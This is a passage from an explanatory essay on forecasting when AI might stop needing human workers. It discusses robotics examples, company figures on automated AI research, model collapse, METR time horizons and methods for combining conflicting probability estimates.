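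Lee wasn't sure that replacing workers would speed up chip factories, since routine work there is probably automated already and people mostly deal with the exceptions. If he is right, strong demand for chips won't by itself bring quick automation. Cotra would like to see a study of what people in a chip factory do, which would be better evidence on this question than the delivery robots are.

The cause of delay is better understood for driverless cars. Lee recalls that about ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, and people tried to work out when it would reach 99.99%. Cutting failures from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand would take less than seven years if the failure rate halved every year, but more than thirteen if it halved every two years. We can't infer the rate of improvement from the 99% figure, especially if the remaining failures are the unusual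 ones.

Lee accepts that Waymo's technology now basically works, but he expects it to take years before most taxis are driverless, because building factories and getting regulators' approval take time. Waymo already carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, and according to its own analyses, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But the cars have kept mishandling unusual situations. In 2024 the company recalled its software twice, once after two cars hit the same pickup truck as it was being towed and once after a car hit a telephone pole. It issued another recall in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

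These events support parts of both views. Waymo's cars were delayed for years by the last unusual situations after they handled ordinary ones well, and Lee would expect the same of mining robots. But the delay ended in a service that is safer than human drivers and carries many people. Mining robots may also avoid some of that delay. Regulators have good reason to stop a car that can kill strangers on a public road, while a robot in an empty tunnel could fail and try again. Cotra can also argue that today's AI learns much more broadly than Waymo's early software did, though someone would have to show that this helps robots cope with unusual situations underground.

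A vivid case like the school bus recall can also mislead. Psychologists have long known that people judge events to be more common when examples come easily to mind. A car driving past a stopped school bus is much easier to picture than millions of miles of ordinary driving, but we learn far more from those miles about how often the cars injure people. A success can be just as misleading. Lee saw a robot deliver lunch and concluded that it would soon be everywhere. He had seen that the machine worked, but its spread also depended on repairs and costs he couldn't see that day.

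Starship and Waymo together support Lee's view more than either does alone, but not twice as much, because the two cases are not independent. Both companies build vehicles that move among the public, and both interest Lee because he reports on robots, so he may know less about machines that spread quickly where no journalist was watching.

### Birds, hands and missing chip workers

Lee also compares robots to aircraft. Planes can do things no bird can, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can also land on a branch. He suggests that steel and plastic might similarly never match a human hand, which can sense a light touch and heal after a cut.

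Other people use flight to argue the reverse, since aircraft carry us across oceans without feathers. Both sides agree on the facts, but Lee emphasizes that aircraft can't do everything a bird does, while his opponents emphasize that they do the useful part another way. The useful part is what matters for self-sufficiency, because a robot has to keep a factory running, whatever its hands look like. Lee accepts much of this. He says that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, perhaps after someone fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. The flight analogy then supports his argument only if some essential job requires a hand like ours and nobody can redesign the job.

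Lee's example of a chip industry whose workers all vanish is different because it is hypothetical. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault, and much of this isn't in any textbook. The example is a clear explanation of how lost knowledge could stop a factory, but the decades Lee allows for restarting production are his estimate, which nobody has observed.

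Cotra challenges two parts of the analogy. Her first reply is that the knowledge won't disappear with the workers if companies have already trained AI on their work. This depends on manufacturers recording what their experts do, including how they deal with rare faults, and letting AI developers use the records. Her second reply is that AI could learn the work by trial and error. Here she accepts that the knowledge might be lost but denies that AI would take as long as people to recover it. AI would then have to learn from few attempts, since each failed batch of chips uses up time and materials, and it would have to learn to make new chips before it ran out of working ones.

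Lee's story would be more persuasive if real factories showed the same effect. He thinks the main obstacle to making more chips in America may be the difficulty of transferring tacit knowledge from Taiwan. If new American factories struggled for years even with experts available to help, that would support him. If an AI brought a new factory up to normal output with little expert help, that would be good evidence for Cotra, even though nobody had vanished.

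### What one case can establish

A single case is most useful against a claim that something is impossible. The first airplane flight refuted the claim that a heavy machine could never fly, and the result in chess refutes the claim that a human adviser must always add something to a machine. Living things refute the claim that no physical system could feed, repair and reproduce itself, but they don't show that engineers can build such a system from steel and silicon, or that they will do so this century. Lee thinks building one may require a radically different technology that takes decades to develop, while Cotra thinks very capable AI might get there sooner by designing tiny machines that are partly biological.

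Analogies can also suggest causes that researchers can then test. In 1934, a pharmacologist noticed that a new drug made the tails of mice curl into an S, as only morphine was known to do. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and people within a few years showed that it did. Nineteenth-century physicists had less success treating atoms as tiny tuning forks and searching the light they gave off for musical patterns, because the real explanation was quantum mechanics. Lee's delivery robots suggest two things that people can check nearly as soon as the pharmacologist checked his guess: how long a humanoid robot works before it needs a repair, and how much of that repair another robot can do.

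## What does AI's present performance show about its future need for people?

Chess and delivery robots are analogies for something nobody has seen, but we can observe directly the work AI does today. AI companies now publish figures on that work, and people draw opposite conclusions from them. Some argue that AI will always need us because it needs us now, while others argue that it has improved so fast that it will soon stop needing us.

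Neither argument is decisive, because we would expect to see the evidence for it whether or not AI keeps needing people. Chess programs still benefited from human advisers in 2005 and later stopped needing them, so needing help today doesn't show that a machine always will. Fast improvement can also mislead, because a machine may master ordinary cases quickly and then take years to handle unusual ones, as Waymo's cars did. We can test both arguments with likelihood ratios.

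Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that AI companies will be able to do all their research without people by the end of 2028. She then learns that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. She might give such rapid gains an 85% chance of happening if the companies will reach that point by the end of 2028, and a 55% chance if they won't, since agents could improve quickly at short tasks and then get stuck on long ones. The gains are then about 1.5 times as likely in the first case as in the second, which raises her estimate from 30% to about 40%.

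A sceptic might reply that the agents still failed more than half the time. That result had perhaps an 80% chance of occurring if people will be unnecessary by 2028, and a 90% chance if they won't. The ratio of 0.89 lowers her estimate to 37%. These inputs are invented, but anyone who wants a much bigger change in either direction has to explain why the other side didn't expect the same results. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a 2025 workshop, describes the same split among observers. Some saw the use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was coming, and others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

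### What the companies count

The 46% comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the coding agents that the company's researchers use. On tasks of four to eight hours, the agents' success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that the rate was 72% for answering technical questions but only 29% for building environments for training and testing models.

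Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so the success rate could change even if the agents don't improve. For example, suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones throughout the year. If 26% of the tasks were easy in March and 72% were easy in October, the overall rate would rise from 23% to 46%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes may explain part of the rise. They probably don't explain all of it, since researchers have been giving agents longer and more complex work during the year, which would tend to lower the rate.

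Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). Staff handed only 11.9% of changes entirely to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April, yet AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code. Anthropic's numbers are just as mixed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the code Anthropic adopted, while *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) puts the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision at 26%, up from 1% in March.

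| Company and month | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November | Adopted code that AI wrote | Over 90% |
| OpenAI, October | Two-to-four-hour tasks given to agents that they finished unaided | 46% |
| Anthropic, August | Research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 26% |
| Google DeepMind, September | Code changes handed entirely to agents | 11.9% |

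All four figures could be true of one company in the same week. If an engineer gets a hundred lines from Claude and rewrites one, the change adds to the share of code that AI wrote, but it would also count toward Google DeepMind's 88%. OpenAI's figure leaves out the jobs that researchers kept for themselves. Google DeepMind's figure depends on how far staff trust an agent with a whole change, so staff caution could keep it low even if agents were capable of more. To measure how much the companies need people, someone would have to remove the people and see what work still got done.

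The figures also measure activity more than progress. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on that model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. The company's index of Gemini's abilities had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) also finds no appreciable speed-up in the public record of improvements to algorithms. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that by the end of November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting self-improvement with the recent leap in its models.

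Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows why AI could do a lot of the work without speeding up the whole very much. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast, and people do the rest at their old speed, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI works ten times as fast as people and does 20% of the work, research goes only 1.2 times as fast. If AI does 60% of the work, research goes 2.2 times as fast, and at 90% it goes 5.3 times as fast. So research might speed up only slightly until AI does most of the work, and the lack of acceleration so far is only weak evidence against the view that people will soon be unnecessary.

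Ordinary software companies show the same effect. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied more than 700 of them (summarised in UA.News' *Study*). After introducing coding agents, the companies produced 30% more code but didn't complete significantly more of their planned tasks. Changes took 49% longer to get from submission into the product, because people had more to review.

### Clark's forecast for 2028

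Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI could soon do the remaining work as well. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), he gave at least a 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement would be possible by the end of 2028. He put the chance for 2027 at 30% and didn't expect it in 2026. If that still isn't possible at the end of 2027, a 60% forecast should fall to about 43%, since 30 of the remaining 70 percentage points are for 2028.

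Much of his evidence comes from tests of AI engineering. In late 2024, the best AI could reproduce the results of about 21.5% of the scientific papers in the hardest part of one test, and by December 2025 another AI reached 95.5%. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the training of a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the training 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. On a harder test, in which AI gives a small model its final training, the best systems scored 25 to 28%, while versions trained by people scored 51%.

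Clark's argument relies on a distinction Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues drew in 2014 between progress through effort, which planners can roughly schedule, and progress through insight, which they can't. Clark thinks AI research is mostly effort. People make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and make it bigger again. Someone only occasionally has an idea like the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In May he expected full automation in 2028 instead of 2027 because he thought AI couldn't yet invent radical new ideas.

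The evidence since then supports him a little. The pre-training researchers for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, one of them credited the company's coding agent with identifying key insights, according to Infobae. Another said his main idea had only worked well after the agent suggested a change. But the researchers who handle later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. OpenAI's September data also showed agents doing more of nearly every kind of research work except high-level planning, which they still rarely do, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

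Armstrong and his colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needed unpredictable insight, and AI helped to prove it in November 2026. That makes it hard to argue that machines can contribute only effort. If enough computing power can produce insights, spending more on computing may solve some problems that seemed to need a genius. Still, this doesn't show when the next insight will come, and a mathematician can recognise a correct proof much more easily than a company can recognise a good research programme.

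We can also extend OpenAI's trend to Clark's date, the end of 2028. If the odds of success keep multiplying as fast as they did between March and October, agents will by then complete about 98% of tasks of up to eight hours. But if developing a new model takes a thousand such tasks, the chance of getting every one right at the first attempt is less than one in 500 million. People make mistakes too, but they notice them and try again. If agents caught 99% of their own failures and could redo those tasks until they succeeded, the chance of a faultless project would be about 82%. Clark's forecast therefore depends heavily on how well AI can check its own work.

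The answer also depends on which of Clark's definitions we use. He writes of an AI that could "plausibly autonomously build its own successor", a frontier model that can train a successor, and research that AI automates from end to end. An AI that only followed a recipe invented by people might meet the second definition and still need people for new ideas. If none of this has happened by the end of 2028, Clark expects to conclude that today's methods have some fundamental deficiency. That conclusion would be premature, because his estimate leaves up to a 40% chance of a miss, which could also result from a shortage of computing power, a new law or a decision to keep people involved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects to have a "whole research lab in a data center" but still wants people to set the goals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*.

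Other informed people give very different answers. Most of the researchers whom Gladstone AI interviewed, some of them from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, expected self-improving AI within three to 12 months. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was "pretty far from the end state", according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares Clark's 60% with an August 2025 forecast by experts and superforecasters, who gave an 8 to 20% chance that growth in effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) would triple by 2029. The two forecasts are compatible, because AI could take over research without tripling that growth, but the forecasters seem to expect quite different things.

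If Clark is right, AI will stop needing people for research. It will still need them to connect the data centre to the grid.

### Learning without new human data

Martin Mills thought that AI would always need people because models get worse when they learn from their own output. Researchers call this model collapse. For example, suppose a fact appears in one of every thousand sentences people write. If a model produces a thousand sentences with the same frequencies, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. A new model trained only on those sentences can't learn the fact or pass it on. Over many generations of models, more and more rare facts disappear.

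Ilia Shumailov and his colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on the previous one's output. A passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of differently coloured jackrabbits by the ninth generation. But when the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

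Matthias Gerstgrasser and his colleagues explained in the same year why keeping old data helps so much. In a simple statistical model, each generation adds some random error. If new output replaces all earlier data, the errors pile up, and after 100 generations the total is 100 times what it was after one. If each generation instead adds its output to everything that came before, the hundredth batch makes up only a hundredth of the data. It adds only 1/100², or a ten-thousandth, of the first generation's error. The total is then the first generation's error multiplied by

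1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations there are.

So model collapse is strong evidence that developers shouldn't throw away human text, but weak evidence that they will always need more of it. To improve, and not just avoid collapse, a model needs something new to learn from. One source is self-play, which took AlphaZero from the rules of chess to superhuman strength. Another is practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that such practice alone had raised one model's score on a mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%, though people had written the problems and the text the model first learned from. In *Absolute Zero*, another 2025 project, a model invented its own programming problems and ran the code to check its answers, but it too had first learned from human text.

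Companies already use AI to generate and filter training text and to grade models' answers, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They still pay human experts millions of dollars a day. We would expect both if human data were useful but replaceable, and also if it were essential for subjects where computers can't check the answers. Either way, models will need fresh information about a changing world, but some of it could come from cameras, instruments and experiments.

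### Who checks the answers

Mathematics is the easiest place to see what people still do, because so many results came out in 2026. In *Self-sustaining space economies; AI for science progress*, Clark thinks it is becoming unremarkable for computers to extend human knowledge. His example is a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an open problem about quantum computers, which a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence found on the third day of a run. The proof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote in November that human experts had also gone through the proof and understood it.

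People did different work on other proofs. In October, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof that two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems are false. An Anthropic model had produced the original proof, which they simplified and strengthened. In December, an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The company's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

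AI may not have needed people for all of this. Alman and Vassilevska Williams made the result better and easier to read, but the original proof already showed that the assumptions were false. Once a formal version has passed a proof checker, a mathematician who reads it adds understanding and some protection against errors in how the theorem was stated. People are harder to replace in choosing the question. Mathematicians had worked on these problems for years and agreed that they mattered, so AI didn't have to work out which questions were worth answering.

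Published successes also don't show how often AI fails. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* contrasts Google DeepMind's best mathematical results with a systematic test on 700 open problems. According to Clark, the mathematicians who ran the test found 13 solutions and thought one of them was interesting. The test was in early 2026, and AI has since solved much harder problems. A low success rate also matters less in mathematics than in most work, because a proof checker can reject hundreds of bad proofs with almost no effort.

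In other fields, bad answers take more work to find. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the new bottleneck in science and says the biggest question for policymakers is how to validate all the ideas AI will generate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct. Checking may also continue after the work is in use. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people made almost nine in ten of the later changes to agent-written code.

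In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. One good reason to expect such a gap is that a model can practise a checkable task millions of times without a human grader. If the gap persists, AI could prove every theorem we give it and still need people to judge which research is worth doing.

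However, OpenAI's figures don't fit this explanation well. Agents had a 69% success rate at communication tasks, which seem open-ended, but only 25% at code for running models, which engineers can test. Some work is evidently difficult for agents even when it can be checked. Open-ended work may also come within AI's reach. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a comparison of decisions in AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Choosing a good next step is easier than choosing a five-year goal, but it was one of the things people were expected to do better than AI.

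### Physical work and the hundred steps

Research happens mostly on computers, where AI has made much more difference than it has to work with equipment. Even within science, researchers used AI a great deal but got less help from it in the laboratory, according to a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

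Factories have used robots for decades. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and nearly 4.7 million in operation. Most repeat a few movements in a place that engineers have prepared for them. Since 2001, the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has had a factory where robots build other robots, reportedly for up to 30 days without supervision. These robots still depend on parts and electricity from outside, and people return after a month. A quarter of a century later, we still have nothing close to a robot economy that runs itself. Companies can automate the middle of a supply chain almost completely and still need people at both ends.

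Humanoid robots could in principle do the more varied work, but there are far fewer of them. The research firm Omdia estimates that companies shipped roughly 13,000 in 2025. That November, the American company Figure described eleven months of work by its robots at a BMW factory in South Carolina. Figure said they had moved more than 90,000 metal parts from racks to a welding station in about 1,250 hours of running time, which is fewer hours than one full-time worker would have worked in that period. Its target was to place over 99% of the parts correctly, and a rate of exactly 99% would have meant about 900 misplaced parts. The robots' forearms, which have to fit motors and wiring into a small space, failed more often than any other component.

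Robots' hands are also becoming more capable. In the same month, Physical Intelligence reported that its robots had made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Learning from their own attempts had roughly halved the robots' failures on some of the hardest tasks. Folding laundry used to be a standard example of something robots couldn't do, so this is evidence of progress towards general physical skill. It is weaker evidence about repairs, where every fault can be different and a mistake may break the machine.

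Even very good robots might leave something undone. Suppose keeping AI running takes 100 necessary steps, from mining quartz to replacing transformers, and each has a 99% chance of being possible without people by some date. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are possible is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

In 2025, Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, said that if an AI's picture of the world has a 1% error rate, its plan is about as good as chance after 50 to 100 steps, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis says AI isn’t a ‘silver bullet’*.

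People who expect early self-sufficiency reply that the steps are not independent. A robot that can repair any pump can probably repair one at a mine, a power station or a chip factory. Suppose there is a 95% chance that somebody develops a general robot, and that with such a robot each step has a 99.99% chance of being possible. Without one, each step has only an 80% chance. The overall chance for each step is still about 99%, but the chance that all 100 are possible is now about 94%.

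Dependence between steps can also lower the overall chance of success. If we knew that AI would fail at exactly one of the 100 steps, but not which one, each step would still have a 99% chance of success, while the chance of completing all of them would be zero. A 99% chance at each step is therefore compatible with any overall chance from 0 to 99%. To narrow that range, we need to know whether one solution would work for all the steps and whether any step is unusually hard.

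OpenAI's results are a small piece of evidence that general-purpose systems don't become equally good at everything at once. Within a single company, the same family of models succeeded at 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another. But machines may avoid a step they can't do, for example by using a different material or redesigning a part. If they had an independent 90% chance of getting around each such obstacle, the 37% would rise to 90%. A list of 100 things people do today is therefore a poor guide to what machines will have to do.

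### What the time horizon measures

The trend that people cite most often for rapid progress is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long each takes a skilled person. Agents usually do well on short tasks and worse on long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the AI has a 50% chance of success, so h is the 50% time horizon. This horizon doesn't measure how long the AI works, which may be minutes.

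According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the length of task Claude could complete, measured by how long it takes a person, rose from about four minutes in March 2024 (Claude Opus 3) to an hour and a half a year later (Claude Sonnet 3.7) and 12 hours a year after that (Claude Opus 4.6). This is a 180-fold increase in two years, or a doubling about every 3.2 months. Anthropic writes that if the trend holds, in 2027 AI could manage tasks that take a person weeks. At that rate, AI would reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a year of human work, in early 2028.

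Running a power station requires much more than a 50% chance of success. If b is 1, an AI with a 12-hour horizon at 50% reliability would have a horizon of three hours at 80%, seven minutes at 99% and 43 seconds at 99.9%. The estimates for 99% and 99.9% are rough, because METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure rare failures. If the shape of the curve stays the same, each doubling of the 50% horizon also doubles the horizon at every other level of reliability. It would then take about ten doublings for the 99.9% horizon to grow from 43 seconds to 12 hours, or less than three years at the recent pace.

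That pace is becoming hard to check. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Ajeya Cotra thought in early 2026 that a horizon of about 100 hours by the end of the year was not unreasonable. Longer tasks are expensive to create because each one takes skilled people weeks of paid work. The tasks also have clear instructions and a definite way to score the result, and many real jobs lack both. An employee may spend most of a week-long job finding out what other people want.

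The horizon is best as evidence about long stretches of well-defined computer work. We would expect it to grow rapidly in 2026 whether people become unnecessary for AI research by 2028 or AI still needs their ideas in 2040. The horizon is less informative about physical work, where the length of a task is often not the main difficulty. An electrician may need twenty minutes to replace a failed breaker in a data centre, but a model that can do a year's programming still can't replace it without a suitable robot on site.

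## How should conflicting evidence be combined into one stated confidence?

Someone who has read about METR's time horizons and Timothy B. Lee's delivery robots has good reasons to expect an early date for AI to stop needing people, and good reasons to expect a late one. To say how confident she is that it will happen by 2036, she has to combine these reasons into one probability, though some people think she shouldn't try.

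### Whether to give a number at all

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against basing policy on estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, but they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and nobody can explain the figures quoted in this debate. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. For extinction by AI, we have neither past cases nor a reliable model. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it very close to zero.

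A forecaster's good record wouldn't settle which figure to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet showing reliably that she is the worse forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with a Brier score.

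This is a strong objection to relying on anyone's estimate of a very small risk. It is weaker against Ajeya Cotra's 50% for self-sufficient AI by 2036, or a figure such as 3% for Lee, because a moderate number of forecasts can reveal errors of that size. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting AI milestones, as long as people can agree on whether a milestone has been reached.

The usual reply is that a decision implies a probability even if nobody states it. In an earlier example, keeping human crews trained to run the power grid was worthwhile if self-sufficient AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving. An official who accepts the cost estimates behind that threshold is acting as if the chance is above 10% if she pays for the crews, and below 10% if she refuses. Declining to name a figure only makes her judgement harder to challenge. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds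 that studies of AI catastrophe usually express uncertainty through stories and scenarios, which makes precautions hard to compare.

Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Their best practical suggestion is to choose policies that help whether the risk is high or low. A yearly count of the people AI needs would qualify because it costs little. The grid crews wouldn't, because they are well worth the money if the risk is 50% but a waste if it is 3%.

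Words are also a poor substitute for numbers. In his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander points out that people are "very unlikely" to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda Galaxy by 2050, though reaching the galaxy would require completely new physics. A space agency might make different plans for a 5% chance and a 25% chance, but "unlikely" covers both. He adds that saying "5%" claims no more knowledge than saying "unlikely".

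### What a range adds

A single number can't show how much evidence is behind it. Suppose one coin is known to be fair and another could have any bias. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. If each then lands heads ten times in a row, the chance stays at 50% for the fair coin, but Laplace's rule gives 11/12, or about 92%, for the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes the weight of evidence (how much there is) from its balance (how far it favours one side).

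Some philosophers think people with little evidence should hold a range of probabilities. The range is like a committee whose members each have an exact probability and revise it when they learn something new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing red is one third, while the chance of blue could be anything from zero to two thirds. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No exact probabilities can justify both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. Both choices make sense if people hold a range and dislike unknown odds.

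The philosopher Adam Elga disagrees. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that ranges lead to bad decisions. Suppose someone gives a 30 to 70% chance that AI will stop needing people by 2100, and a friend offers her two bets:

- She wins $15 if AI still needs people in 2100 and loses $10 if it doesn't.
- She wins $15 if AI has stopped needing people and loses $10 if it hasn't.

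At 70%, she would expect to lose $2.50 on the bet that AI still needs people. At 30%, she would expect to lose the same amount on the other bet. Her range therefore seems to let her refuse both, even though taking both would earn her $5 whatever happens. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people with ranges can make sensible sequences of decisions. For instance, if she knows that both bets are coming, she can plan to accept them together.

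Even if stating a range is rational, people still have to decide how to act on it. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes an assessor who thinks an error is at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as one head in one toss, a range of 25 to 50%. If a precaution is worthwhile only above 40%, she can't decide from the range alone whether to take it. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that a cautious regulator could use the top of a range, while one who wants to avoid unnecessary rules could use the bottom.

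For most purposes, it seems best to give one number and say what would change it. A person might say her confidence is 20% and would rise to 40% if robots ran a power station alone for a month. That shows others how firmly she holds her view and gives them something to check.

### Counting the same fact twice

A reader can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent, which is rare in this debate. Suppose she gives a 20% chance that AI companies will be able to do all their research without people by the end of 2028. She then reads a survey of AI researchers, a model that extends a trend and an essay that compares research to chess. All three favour an early date, but they are all based on watching coding agents improve, so they are not independent.

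Suppose fast improvement in the agents had an 80% chance of happening if the companies will get there by 2028 and a 40% chance if they won't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose also that each author would be optimistic 90% of the time if the agents were improving fast and 10% of the time if they weren't.

| What the reader counts | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Her new credence |
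|---|---|---|---|---|
| One optimistic author | 74% | 42% | 1.8 | 31% |
| Three, treated as independent | 41% | 7% | 5.5 | 58% |
| Three, allowing for the shared fact | 58% | 29% | 2.0 | 33% |

The second and third authors should change her confidence by only about two percentage points. Adding more authors like them could never raise the combined ratio above 2, because they tell her only that the agents are improving fast, and that fact supports a ratio of at most 2.

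Sceptics can make the same mistake. Someone might count Lee's forecast, his story about Starship's robots and an investor's gloomy article about delivery robots as three reasons to expect delay, when all three come from the same few companies. Listing facts instead of sources helps avoid this. A reader can then ask how surprising each fact would be to someone who already knew the others. If it wouldn't be surprising at all, its ratio is 1.

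### Averaging two forecasts

A reader who can't decide between Cotra and Lee might average them. Cotra calls hers a "10-year 50% forecast", and 3% can again stand in for Lee's. The plain average is 26.5%. Another method averages the logarithms of the odds. Cotra's odds are 1 and Lee's are 3/97, or about 0.031, so the combined odds are

√(1 × 0.031) ≈ 0.176

which is a probability of about 15%.

The plain average suits a reader who thinks only one of Cotra and Lee understands the situation but can't tell which. If each account has a 50% chance of being right, the overall chance is 26.5%. Averaging log-odds suits a reader who thinks both are imperfectly estimating how strongly the same evidence favors one outcome.

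The methods differ most when someone is extremely confident. If Lee's figure were 0.01% instead of 3%, the plain average would fall only slightly, to 25%, but the log-odds average would fall to 1%. If he said zero, the log-odds average would be zero whatever Cotra said, so a reader should use this method only with people whose extreme figures she trusts.

Averaging log-odds has the clear advantage that the reader gets the same result whether she averages the forecasts before or after updating them on the same evidence. Suppose Cotra and Lee both learn something with a likelihood ratio of 2. Averaging their log-odds gives 26% in either order, while averaging their probabilities gives 42% if done before the update and 36% if done after.

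Both methods assume that the forecasters share most of their evidence. If two people started at 50%, and each reached 70% because of something the other didn't know, averaging would give 70%. But their separate pieces of evidence each have a likelihood ratio of 7/3, and multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%.

The plain average seems more suitable for Cotra and Lee because they disagree about how the world works, not just about how to weigh a few results. The choice of method often won't change the decision. Here, both averages are above the 10% threshold for training grid crews.

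### When to give way to someone who disagrees

Averaging two people's estimates gives them equal weight, which isn't always right. Suppose two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 per person while the other gets $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, neither should stay confident. One could reasonably trust her own answer more if she had used a calculator or her friend had been drinking. But she can't conclude that he is bad at arithmetic just because he got a different answer.

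A reader can also defer to different people on different parts of a question. Cotra measures AI systems for a living, and Lee has spent years reporting on robots. In an example with invented figures, the reader might follow Cotra in giving a 70% chance that AI will be clever enough to run its own supply chain by 2036, and Lee in giving a 15% chance that there will be enough reliable robots by then. Multiplying these gives about 10%, which is lower than either average of their overall forecasts. The reader would have to add some probability for Cotra's other route, through tiny, partly biological machines.

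Experts on this subject often don't move any closer to agreement. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Cotra, Rob Wiblin said that sensible people's estimates of how much AI will add to economic growth range from 0.3 percentage points a year to 1,000% a year or more, even after hearing each other's reasons. Cotra thinks this is partly because each side has an explanation for the other's mistakes. People who expect slow change say that enthusiasts always predict a revolution and forget the obstacles. People who expect fast change say that sceptics always assume obstacles, and that the ones they name turn out to be too small to keep growth at 2%.

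Either explanation could be true, but people could offer it whether their opponents were right or wrong, so it is weak evidence about who is right. A better reason to discount an opponent would be that she missed a particular obstacle or has a record of missing similar ones.

### How a view should move

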